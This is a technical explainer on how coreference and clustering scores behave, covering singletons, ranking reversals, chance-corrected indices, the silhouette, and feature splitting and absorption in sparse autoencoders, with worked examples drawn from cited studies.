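Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution*, scored a baseline that links no mentions. They used ECB+, a collection of news articles in which annotators had grouped mentions of the same event across articles. The baseline received the correct mentions and put each one in its own group.

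| Score | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B-cubed | 45.2 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Entity CEAF | 86.7 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| LEA | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| CoNLL average | – | – | 38.8 |

B-cubed precision is always 100 for this baseline, because each mention is alone in its group and no group can contain a wrong mention. B-cubed recall is the number of reference groups divided by the number of mentions. LEA's 35.0 is the share of mentions that are singletons in the reference. These scores depend only on the dataset, so they don't measure how well any program works. When Cattan and colleagues excluded singletons, all of these scores fell to zero.

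Real systems also scored lower when singletons were left out. The CoNLL average of a 2019 system fell from 79.5 to 67.6, and that of Cattan and colleagues' own system fell from 81.0 to 71.1. Neither system's MUC score changed. The average for Cattan and colleagues' system fell further, to 48.6, when it also had to find the mentions itself and the articles were no longer sorted in advance by the event they reported.

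If singletons only raised every score by the same amount, they would be a nuisance and little more. Cattan and colleagues use a small invented example to show that they can also reverse a ranking. The text concerns two nominations for US surgeon general. The reference has ten mentions:

- five singletons: "News", "Emory University", "confirmed", "yesterday" and "announcement"
- one nomination: {name, approached}
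- the other nomination: {names, nominates, decision}

System 1 finds all ten mentions. It correctly leaves the first four on their own but puts the other six in one group, so it confuses the two nominations. System 2 keeps the nominations apart, and its only linking error is adding "announcement" to the first. But it misses "confirmed" and "yesterday" and gets two boundaries wrong, marking "News that" instead of "News" and "Emory" instead of "Emory University".

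| | MUC | B-cubed | Entity CEAF | LEA | CoNLL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, without singletons | 75.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| System 2, without singletons | 85.7 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| System 1, with singletons | 75.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 69.0 | 76.8 |
| System 2, with singletons | 85.7 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 50.0 | 59.2 |

System 2 is clearly better at linking mentions, yet counting singletons turns its 29-point lead into a deficit of nearly 18 points.

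System 1's B-cubed recall is 100 because it finds every mention and splits no true group. For precision, its four correct singletons get full marks and its six merged mentions get 1/6, 2/6, 2/6, 3/6, 3/6 and 3/6, totalling 2.33, so precision is 6.33/10, or 63. For System 2, six of the ten reference mentions appear in the output with their whole group, so recall is 60. Its precision is 58 because "News that" and "Emory" score zero. Each wrong boundary lowers both of System 2's scores, since it counts as a missed mention and an invented one.

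The swing is even larger under entity CEAF, which weights a singleton as much as any other group. System 1 gets 4.67 points of similarity, four of them from its singletons. System 2 gets 1.8, all from the two nominations.

Including singletons can also reverse the ranking of real systems. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without singletons for all ten entries in a 2026 competition covering 19 languages. DAggerCoref was just ahead of Stanza without singletons, by 67.56 to 67.00, but almost ten points behind with them, by 58.75 to 68.53. DAggerCoref had output almost no singletons, so the gap mostly reflects a decision about what to output and is weak evidence of which system links better.

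Counting singletons doesn't always reverse a ranking, however. *A Benchmark of Rule-Based and Neural Coreference Resolution in Dutch Novels* (Poot and van Cranenburgh, 2020) compared a rule-based program with a neural one on two Dutch datasets, and on each, the same program won with or without singletons. But on the dataset of mostly news and Wikipedia articles, counting singletons raised the neural program's score from 52.76 to 71.53 and its lead from about six points to 16. The annotators of that dataset had worked from a list of candidate mentions that software extracted by grammatical form, which made the singletons easy for another program to find.

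Supplying the correct mentions removes differences in detection but doesn't solve the problem, because a program that links nothing then gets every singleton right. That is how Cattan and colleagues' baseline reached 62.3. Poot and van Cranenburgh point out that supplying only the mentions that have a partner is no better, because it reveals that every mention links to another.

### What the average hides

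Averaging MUC with the other scores does not necessarily cancel their errors, even though MUC's faults are opposite to theirs. Porada notes that MUC, B-cubed and CEAF are often highly correlated on popular test sets, and when they are, the average loses little information. The average is least informative about outputs that do very well on one score and badly on another.

A recent study of Bengali has a clear example of this. In *Quality over Quantity*, Biswas and Dyer (2026) kept five language models fixed and trained a small classifier on their activations to predict whether two mentions refer to the same thing, which is close to probing. They supplied the correct mentions and grouped together any that the classifier's links connected. The results below are for training on a mixture of human and automatic annotations.

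| Model | CoNLL average | MUC | B-cubed | Entity CEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL-Large | 66.7 | 96.6 | 66.8 | 36.7 |
| BanglaBERT-Base | 63.1 | 96.3 | 65.7 | 27.2 |
| BERT-Base-Uncased | 63.1 | 95.7 | 66.2 | 27.3 |
| RemBERT | 62.8 | 96.2 | 65.7 | 26.5 |
| mBERT | 62.3 | 96.7 | 67.1 | 23.2 |

MUC is close to perfect in every row while entity CEAF is never above 37, a gap that Biswas and Dyer recognised as a sign of over-linking. The average still looks respectable, in the sixties. The reference has 3.96 groups per document on average, and the system based on MuRIL-Large produced 1.77. Its best version made 55,107 wrong links and missed only 1,616 correct ones. Most of the wrong links joined mentions that were far apart, at an average distance of 20 sentences. Biswas and Dyer trace many of them to polite pronouns such as *tini*, a formal word for both "he" and "she", which a passage may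 use for several respected people.

The MUC scores are even less informative than they seem. The test set has 3,183 mentions in 71 documents, with 3.96 groups per document, or about 281 groups in total. Putting all the mentions in each document into one group would get a MUC score of about 96.5 by the formula given earlier, and all five systems score within a point of that. Since MUC makes up a third of the average, merging everything would add about 32 points to the average from MUC alone.

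This casts some doubt on another of the study's results. BERT-Base-Uncased, which had seen no Bengali in its original training, averaged 63.82 without any coreference training, the highest of the five under that condition. Biswas and Dyer suggest that the model picks up structural patterns that don't depend on knowing the language. That is possible, but a high floor in the score might also explain much of the result.

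They also argue that the imbalance doesn't affect comparisons between their training methods, because they measured all of them in the same way. That seems too strong. In their main comparison, training on 41 carefully annotated documents averaged 64.36, and training on a larger mixed set averaged 63.59. A method can gain 0.77 points just by merging a little less or a little more. In the table above, MuRIL-Large leads mBERT by more than four points, and all of the lead comes from entity CEAF, since mBERT is slightly ahead on the other two scores.

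Before their main experiments, Biswas and Dyer ran a check that uses none of these scores. For each of ten models, they compared the average similarity between mentions of the same thing with the average similarity between mentions of different things. In three models, both averages were above 0.94 and differed by less than 0.01. No threshold could separate the entities in these models, so Biswas and Dyer excluded them. They note that a model that failed this check would still get a high MUC score.

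The average can rank a useless output above a somewhat better one. In Nath and colleagues' recordings of people weighing blocks, the output that merged nearly everything averaged 35.3. A baseline that linked remarks about the same blocks and weights averaged 26.7, although it scored about three times as high on B-cubed and five times as high on entity CEAF. On their other dataset, the merged output from Llama 2 averaged 69.7, compared with 68.2 for a trained system. That dataset has only about two groups per discussion, so merging everything does less damage.

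Duron-Tejedor and colleagues think averaging the scores is probably worse than keeping them apart, because they have so little in common. The Bengali results support this view. A reader would suspect over-linking at once from the three columns, but not from the average alone.

### Remedies and what they cost

LEA avoids the credit for detection and the one-to-one rule, but it doesn't deal with singletons. It gives each singleton a link to itself, so Cattan and colleagues' no-link baseline still scores 35.0. In their example with two systems, LEA also ranked the worse system higher, by 69.0 to 50.0. Duron-Tejedor and colleagues cite a further criticism, that LEA violates the triangle inequality, so two groupings can both be close to a third without being reasonably close to each other. Very similar outputs can then get very different scores.

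Cattan and colleagues propose scoring mention detection and linking separately. The detection score counts all mentions, including singletons, while the usual coreference scores measure linking and leave singletons out. In their example, System 1 is better at detection, by 100 to 66.7, and System 2 is better at linking, by 86.5 to 57.5. But linking errors that involve singletons still count, so System 2 loses points for adding "announcement" to a nomination.

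The organisers of the 2026 competition follow much the same plan. Novák and colleagues rank the entries by the CoNLL average without singletons, averaged over 27 datasets. They also publish the average with singletons, the separate results for MUC, B-cubed, CEAF, BLANC and LEA with precision and recall, and two scores for detection. Readers can therefore find out why two entries changed places, as DAggerCoref and Stanza did.

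Their main score also has a loophole. A mention counts as found if the program marks its head, the central word of the phrase, even if the rest of the boundaries are wrong. For "the new president of the company", marking "president" is enough. This rule is reasonable, because without it a misplaced "the" could lower the score as much as a missed entity. But three of the ten entries marked only the heads and lost no points for it. One of them, LLM-LatticeNLP, came first among the entries based on large language models with 74.32. When the organisers required exact boundaries, its score fell to 41.83, while a rival's fell only from 68.69 to 65.30, so the official ranking has these two in the wrong order for a user who needs whole phrases.

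Another approach is to count each kind of error instead of producing one number. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (2026) criticizes the field for still relying on aggregate scores, even though tools for finer analysis exist. Poot and van Cranenburgh used one such tool, which separates wrongly merged entities from wrongly split ones. Their results on a test set of Dutch novels follow.

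| Program | Merged entities | Split entities | Missing mentions | Missing entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 476 | 587 | 379 | 154 |
| Neural | 321 | 420 | 511 | 369 |

The neural program made fewer merges and fewer splits, yet its overall score on these novels was lower, at 63.55 against 69.86. The last two columns help explain why. A program that misses a mention also cannot link it wrongly, so counts of merges and splits are hard to compare between programs that find different numbers of mentions.

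Leaving singletons out also creates a problem, because the main score then gives a program no credit for noticing that someone appears only once, and no penalty for inventing a mention that it links to no other. In *Manon Lescaut*, the 56 singletons are less than half a percent of the mentions but 28% of the characters. Duron-Tejedor and colleagues point out that scholars who want to know the "population" of a novel need them. Singletons also matter in medical records, where a doctor may mention a diagnosis only once. A separate detection score shows whether the program found the mention, but not whether it recognised that the mention stood alone.

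Duron-Tejedor and colleagues would instead report results separately for long groups, short groups and singletons, which in a novel correspond roughly to main characters, minor characters and people mentioned once. They admit that this makes it harder to rank programs, but they don't think the existing scores allow a sound ranking anyway. Their method doesn't resolve every case. If a novel mentions "the coachman" in three different chapters, there may be no way to tell whether they are one man or three. The annotators have to decide before anyone can score a program.

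## What do cluster scores show about a model's activations?

Some interpretability researchers sort a model's activations into clusters and then look for what the members of each cluster have in common, instead of starting with a concept such as deception and searching for it. This is closer to coreference resolution than a claim about a single latent is, because most clustering algorithms put every token in exactly one group. Researchers can therefore score these clusters with B-cubed without changing it, but the parallel with coreference is only partial for the reference grouping, because concepts overlap.

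K-means and hierarchical clustering are two common algorithms. For k-means, a researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, in advance. The algorithm places K centres among the activations, then repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest centre and moves the centres until the clusters are about as compact as it can make them. Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, so a researcher can stop at any number of clusters.

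### Concepts read off clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied hierarchical clustering to BERT, an early language model. They took about 210,000 tokens of news text, leaving out function words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times. They then divided each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some clusters were finer than the usual linguistic categories. For example, decimal numbers fell into one cluster for percentages and another for sums of money.

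The 87% resembles precision without recall. The annotators judged whether the words in a cluster belonged together, but not whether similar words were in other clusters. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if combined with their nearest neighbour. The researchers collected these judgements to record a hierarchy of concepts, but the result also means that a much smaller number of clusters would probably have looked meaningful too. The annotators' approval is therefore weak evidence that BERT's final layer has 1,000 concepts, or any other number.

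Dalvi and colleagues chose K = 1,000 by trial and error, to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. They had tried the silhouette, explained below, and the elbow method, which plots cluster compactness against K and picks the value where the curve bends. They found neither of these standard methods reliable.

They then compared the clusters with known categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. Of the clusters, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broader categories, the matches rose to 50%, and they concluded that the model had learned the coarser categories. But any cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns, so merging labels cannot reduce the number of matches. Comparing this rise with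 the rise from merging the original labels at random would show how much of it was due to the choice of categories.

Chance is less of a concern for the 30%. The clusters average 210 tokens, and a random group of that size would almost never be 90% one part of speech unless that part of speech dominated the data.

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used the same approach on models trained on code. They also saw no clear bend in the elbow curve and settled on 350 clusters. Their labels were syntactic tags from a code parser. The table shows their results for the final layer of CodeBERT at three matching thresholds.

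| | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match a tag, out of 350 | 332 | 328 | 314 |
| Share of tags with a matching cluster | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The threshold hardly matters here. The choice of row matters more, because about 94% of the clusters match a tag but half of the tags have no matching cluster. Even the second row uses a lenient criterion, since a tag counts as covered if one cluster consists almost entirely of that tag, even when most of the tag's tokens are elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues' overall alignment score averages the two shares and is 0.72 at the 85% threshold. If every token had its own cluster, all clusters would match and all tags would be covered, so the score would be a perfect 1.00.

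The clustering algorithm also affects the result. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) report in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* that hierarchical clustering gives coherent concepts but needs too much memory for large datasets, while K-means can handle them but may give less coherent concepts. Dalvi and colleagues estimated that hierarchical clustering of 200,000 activations would take about 400 gigabytes of memory. K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, which suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), a study of finding words in recorded speech, switching from K-means to hierarchical clustering with the same number of clusters roughly doubled the score for recovering distinct words.

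A third kind of algorithm groups tokens in dense regions and leaves out the rest as noise. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses one with a minimum cluster size of 50, so a concept with only 40 tokens in the sample can't have a cluster of its own. The paper reports the share of tokens that ended up in clusters. Any score for such clusters should come with this figure, for the same reason that a coreference score needs a separate figure for mention detection.

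### Scores that compare clusters with labels

The simplest score is purity. Each cluster takes the label that most of its members have, and purity is the share of all items whose own label agrees with their cluster's:

purity = (1/N) Σ (largest number of same-label items in the cluster)

where the sum runs over the clusters and N is the number of items. Purity ignores splits altogether. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score that counts both kinds of error. It is based on entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to state an item's label or cluster. Two equally common labels have an entropy of one bit, and 16 equally common clusters have an entropy of four.

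- homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)
- completeness = 1 − H(cluster | label) / H(cluster)

H(label | cluster) is the number of bits still needed to identify the label once the cluster is known. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes labels, and completeness is 1 if no label is divided among clusters. V-measure is their harmonic mean.

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that the clusters provide about the labels, H(label) − H(label | cluster). Normalised mutual information (NMI) is usually this number divided by the average of H(label) and H(cluster), and in that form it equals the V-measure.

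The adjusted Rand index (ARI) takes the Rand index, the pair-counting score behind BLANC, and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), with E = (pairs in clusters × pairs in labels) / all pairs

S is the number of pairs of items that share both a cluster and a label, E is the value of S expected if items were shuffled among clusters of the same sizes, and M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a label. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) similarly corrects mutual information for chance.

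Suppose a researcher clusters a model's activations for eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The first two outputs in the table are useless. The third has two clusters, each with six prompts of one kind and two of the other.

| Output | Purity | V-measure (NMI) | B-cubed F1 | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts in one cluster | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
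| Two clusters, each six to two | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the first output, each prompt has its own cluster. No cluster mixes labels, so purity and homogeneity are both 1. Specifying a prompt's cluster takes four bits, or three if its label is known, so completeness is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and V-measure is 0.40. B-cubed precision is 1 and recall is 1/8, which gives an F1 of 0.22. Because no two prompts share a cluster, S and E are both 0, and ARI is also 0.

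The third output is the only one that contains any information about which prompts are harmful, but only the two adjusted scores rank it first. Purity and V-measure rank it below putting each prompt in its own cluster, and B-cubed ranks it below putting all the prompts in one cluster.

V-measure is most inflated when there are many small concepts. With 1,000 tokens and 500 concepts of two tokens each, putting every token in its own cluster gives a V-measure of 0.95. In Rosenberg and Hirschberg's experiment on 1,884 news documents, which annotators had sorted into 12 topics, V-measure was highest at 35 clusters. They argue that having many clusters is not a fault in itself. In a second experiment, on types of emphasis in speech, raising the number beyond about 30 made the clusters more homogeneous while completeness stayed about the same. Their argument is fair if the extra clusters pick out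 real differences. To show that they do, the improvement would have to be larger than the one for random clusters of the same sizes, because homogeneity also tends to rise when items are divided at random.

Readers also have to check what a paper means by "homogeneity". Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, define it as the share of points that lie in the largest piece of their own class. This share is low when a class is split up, so it is a form of completeness. When each of the 16 prompts is in its own cluster, Rosenberg and Hirschberg's homogeneity is 1 and Athreya and Rosen's is 0.125.

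Athreya and Rosen's method starts with every activation alone and joins those within a certain distance of each other, raising the distance until only one cluster remains. To choose the distance at which to read off the clusters, they use the class labels and look for the highest value of

0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity (in their sense)

One of Athreya and Rosen's test sets has 200 images in ten classes. With every image in its own cluster, purity is 1 and their homogeneity is 10/200, so the score is 0.715 before the method has joined any images. The highest score can't be lower than that, whatever the network has learned. They describe choosing the distance this way as a convenience for studying known classes, and users can choose one without the labels, but a high score is still poor evidence that a layer separates the classes.

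### Requirements for a sound score

Text clustering researchers have tried to choose a score by first agreeing on what any good score must do. An influential set of four constraints dates from 2009. Each constraint describes two outputs, one of which should score higher. In the table, letters stand for categories, so {A, A, B} is a cluster with two items of category A and one of B.

| Constraint | Worse output | Better output |
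|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | {A, A, B, B} | {A, A}, {B, B} |
| Completeness | {A, A}, {A, A} | {A, A, A, A} |
| Rag bag | {A, A, A, A, X}, {B, C, D, E} | {A, A, A, A}, {B, C, D, E, X} |
| Size versus quantity | Four pairs broken up, a group of five intact | Four pairs intact, one item removed from the group of five |

The third constraint means that a stray item does less harm in a cluster that is already mixed. The fourth means that one small error in a large group is better than many errors in small groups. To test whether people share these intuitions, the researchers showed eight volunteers pairs of clusterings of news headlines. Out of 40 judgements on each constraint, one went against each of the first three and none against the fourth.

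Of the scores examined, only B-cubed met all four constraints. In the third case, the rag bag, its precision is 0.56 for the better output and 0.49 for the worse one. In the fourth, its recall is 0.88 for the better output and 0.69 for the worse one. Pair-counting scores fail the fourth constraint because both outputs lose exactly four correct pairs. Entropy-based scores fail the third because adding a stray item to a cluster increases the disorder by an amount that depends only on the cluster's size.

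Yet B-cubed gave an F1 of 62.3 to a coreference baseline that linked nothing, and it ranked a useless output first in the example above. These results don't contradict the constraints, because each constraint requires only that one of two slightly different outputs score higher than the other. None of them limits how high a useless output may score or compares the two opposite kinds of useless output. They therefore allow B-cubed to give full marks for every singleton that a program leaves unlinked.

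Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, added the missing requirement, which they call a constant baseline. If items are assigned to clusters at random, the expected score should be the same regardless of the number or sizes of the clusters. They also require monotonicity, a stricter form of the first two constraints. A score must rise whenever an output divides a cluster without separating items that belong together, or joins two clusters that belong to the same category.

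B-cubed and the usual form of NMI are monotone but have no constant baseline. ARI and AMI have both properties. Gösgens and colleagues say a researcher can safely ignore the baseline only if the sizes of all the clusters, not just their number, are known in advance, and they know of no practical case that meets this condition.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the problem with NMI to two sources. The first is that NMI ignores the information in the table showing how many items of each label are in each cluster. The 16 prompts in separate clusters are an extreme case. By mutual information, the cluster numbers reveal every label, but nobody could work out the labels from them without that table, and with one prompt per cluster the table is simply a list of the labels. The second source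 is that NMI divides by an average that includes the entropy of the output, so the score depends on the output in a way unrelated to how well it matches the labels.

In this example the division happens to help, because it lowers the score from 1 to 0.40, so removing it without also making the first correction would be unwise. Jerdee and colleagues' modified score makes both changes. When they tested popular algorithms for finding communities in networks, the biases in the usual score significantly affected which algorithm looked best.

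A score can have both of Gösgens and colleagues' properties and still rank the wrong output higher. Gösgens and colleagues compared two algorithms for a news service that groups articles by event. The first algorithm scored higher on AMI (0.78 to 0.75), and the second scored higher on ARI (0.62 to 0.60). Users preferred the second in a live test. They note that scores based on pairs give more weight to errors in large clusters, which may suit a service that shows its biggest stories first. The opposite weighting might be better for a safety team looking for a rare concept.

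### Scores without labels

When there are no labels, researchers often use the silhouette, which depends only on the distances between points. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The overall score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for compact clusters that are far apart, near 0 if points are about as close to another cluster as to their own, and negative if they are closer to the other one.

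The silhouette is also a common way to choose K. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) tries six values between 3 and 100 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette. Purity would favour the largest K, but the silhouette often favours too few clusters. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of clustering in networks, found that it underestimates the number of clusters when they are only weakly or moderately separated. Silhouette scores are also low for real clusters with irregular shapes, which may be one reason the silhouette didn't work for Dalvi and colleagues, who describe their clusters as irregular.

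Averaging over points gives large clusters most of the weight, as B-cubed does. If a cluster of 90 points has an average silhouette of 0.6 and a cluster of 10 has an average of 0, the overall score is 0.54, and the small cluster's failure barely shows. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) points out that averaging over clusters has the opposite fault of giving small clusters too much weight. In this example, averaging over clusters would give 0.30.

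A more serious problem for interpretability is that the silhouette can be close to zero when a concept is easy to read from the activations. Suppose each activation has 1,000 dimensions with the same amount of random noise, and two classes differ in only one of them, where their averages are four standard deviations apart. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distance between two activations of the same class is about 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. For two activations of different classes it is about 2,000 + 4² = 2,016. The distances themselves are about 44.72 and 44.90, so the silhouette is only

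(44.90 − 44.72) / 44.90 ≈ 0.004

Yet a linear classifier can ignore the other 999 dimensions. The best boundary lies halfway between the two averages, two standard deviations from each, so about 97.7% of the activations are on the correct side. If the researcher kept only the informative dimension, the silhouette would be about 0.7. Real activations don't have equal noise in every dimension, but a few unrelated dimensions with very large values could lower the silhouette in the same way.

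*HypoGeneAgent* (2025), a paper on clustering genes, warns in general terms that the silhouette is sensitive to noisy features and to the choice of distance. Athreya and Rosen recommend cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activations but not their lengths, partly because ordinary distances become nearly equal in many dimensions. Cosine distance makes little difference here. If the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, it raises the silhouette from 0.004 to about 0.008.

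A low silhouette is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing from a layer. For example, *LASA* (2026), a paper on language model safety, computes the silhouette at each layer twice, once with activations grouped by language and once by meaning. Comparing the two values at one layer is safer than interpreting either alone, because the same noise affects both. But a layer where the value for meaning is near zero may still contain the meaning in a few dimensions, and a probe would be a better test.

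A high silhouette has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't depend on what the clusters are about. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clusters prompts from several safety tests and interprets the result as six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and controlled substances. It cites a silhouette of 0.472 as a sign of clear separation. The clusters may well be compact, but a language model supplied their names from an existing list of harms, and the silhouette would be the same under any other names. Clusters based on the length or style of the prompts could score just as well. (The study used embeddings of the prompts, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and not the activations of a model under test.)

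### Good agreement for the wrong reason

Even when researchers have labels, a cluster can match a label because of a nuisance attribute. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) built a case where they knew this would happen. They added a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures, then trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs. They clustered the network's activations at four layers and grouped the images that passed through the same sequence of clusters.

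These groups had a purity of 0.96 for cat against dog. The largest had 4,578 images, all but 52 of them dogs, so a researcher who knew nothing about the patches would probably have called it "dog". However, all but two of its images also had a blue patch. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the patch colours, purity fell to 0.54 and the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, both close to chance for two classes. No score computed on the original images could have shown well whether the groups reflected the animal or the patch colour, because the two almost always occurred together. Telling them apart required new images in which they varied independently.

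Using a chance-corrected score doesn't settle how to interpret a result either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether more than 40 language models group words as people do. It used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. It clustered the models' representations of the items with K-means and compared the clusters with the human categories. Average AMI was about 0.45 for the models' input representations, before any processing of context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Since AMI is close to zero for random clusters of any size, this is good evidence that the representations carry information about the categories.

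The agreement between the models' clusters and human categories is weaker evidence that the models have the same concepts as people. Shani and colleagues set K to the number of human categories, so the results can't show that the models would divide the items into that many groups. They also compared the models with human ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a bat is of birds, and the correlations were below 0.2 for most models. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), two much simpler methods that give each word a single fixed list of numbers, had AMI scores that rivalled those of the large models at their best layers. Much of the agreement may come from which words tend to occur near each other in text, which is the information those two methods use.

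## What happens to the score when one concept is spread over several features?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder can overlap, unlike k-means clusters, and no single latent has to cover a whole concept. A researcher who scores only the best latent for a concept may get a low F1 even if the autoencoder has captured the concept well across several latents. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the matching rule and on what each of those latents captures.

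### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a concept can be spread over several features. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. For example, one autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has a latent for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for those that start with capital "L". Each has poor recall for "starts with L", but together they cover it, and a researcher can easily find both.

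In feature absorption, a general latent seems to represent a concept but does not fire on some cases that a more specific latent covers. Another Gemma autoencoder has a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for "short" and its variants fires instead. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. But when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", zeroing it had no significant effect. So the "short" latent was also carrying the information about the first letter.

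Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the examples on which the general latent fires all look right. If a "deception" latent failed to fire on financial deception because a "fraud" latent fired instead, the "deception" latent's examples would not show the gap.

Both faults lower recall and leave precision unchanged, as a split does in coreference. The parallel is only partial, because the word "short" belongs to both the concept "short" and the concept "starts with S". The specific latent should therefore fire, and the fault is that the general latent doesn't fire too.

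### Why the sparsity penalty favours both

Suppose an activation contains a direction s when a word starts with S, and also a direction w when the word is "short". The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly in either of these ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | s | s |
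| Direction of the specific latent | w | s + w |
| General latent's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Specific latent's activation on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation on other S words | 1 | 1 |

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption always has the lower sparsity penalty in this situation. In their simulation, the general feature is present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. The average total activation is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25 with absorption. The proof slightly overstates this reduction, because most autoencoders fix the length of each direction at 1 and s + w has length √2. The specific latent therefore has to fire at 1.41, which makes the average 0.27, still below 0.30.

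With absorption, the general latent fires on 20 of the 25 words per hundred that start with S. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. If five specific latents each covered 5% of inputs, they would account for every word that starts with S, the general latent would never fire, and absorption would have turned into splitting. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the two faults as degrees of one process. They trace both to a penalty applied to each input separately, so nothing rewards an autoencoder for using the same latent for the same concept on different inputs. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but they have the same incentive because they allow only a fixed number of latents to fire on each token, and absorption frees a place for another latent.

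Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on an input that also had the specific feature. On some inputs where the general feature was weaker, the latent did not fire at all. Whether weak firing counts as a miss depends on the threshold for firing.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a single direction for a family such as fruit replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear, which is closer to a merge. According to its formula, this happens when the sparsity penalty λ reaches α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of family members active together and α measures how far each departs from the family direction. At that threshold, the k − 1 penalties avoided by using one latent equal the k errors of size α² that this introduces. For three members and α = 0.5, the threshold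 is λ = 0.375.

### The first-letter test

To measure both faults in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct labels nobody would dispute. They chose the first letter of a word. The test has five steps:

1. Show the model a few solved examples, such as that "tartan" starts with T, followed by a new word, and record the activation at that word.
2. Train an ordinary linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and test on the rest.
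3. Train further probes that can use only k latents, for k from 1 to 15. If adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
4. Collect the words that the ordinary probe gets right but on which none of the letter's latents fire.
5. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

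The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the ordinary probe gets right.

Chanin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.03 after looking at examples. Real splits typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10 and other latents by less than 0.01, so they expect any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 to work. That seems reasonable for letters, but the gain also depends on how common the separate part is. If a latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.90, adding a second latent that correctly covers another 5% of the concept raises F1 from 0.947 to 0.974. That gain of 0.027 is too small to count as a split. For a safety concept, a rare part missed this way might be the one that matters most.

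They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 2B. Absorption rates were higher in autoencoders with more latents and in those where fewer latents fired at once. Changing these settings didn't solve the problem. The letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents fired, and low precision and high recall when many fired. None of the autoencoders matched the ordinary probe.

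The test probably underestimates absorption, because it requires a single dominant latent and no activation at all from the general ones. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, since by then the model has moved the information about the letter away from the word. Absorption doesn't necessarily explain every miss. If the ordinary probe gets 1,000 words right, the letter's latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those meet the criteria for absorption, the absorption rate is 6% but the latents have missed 15%.

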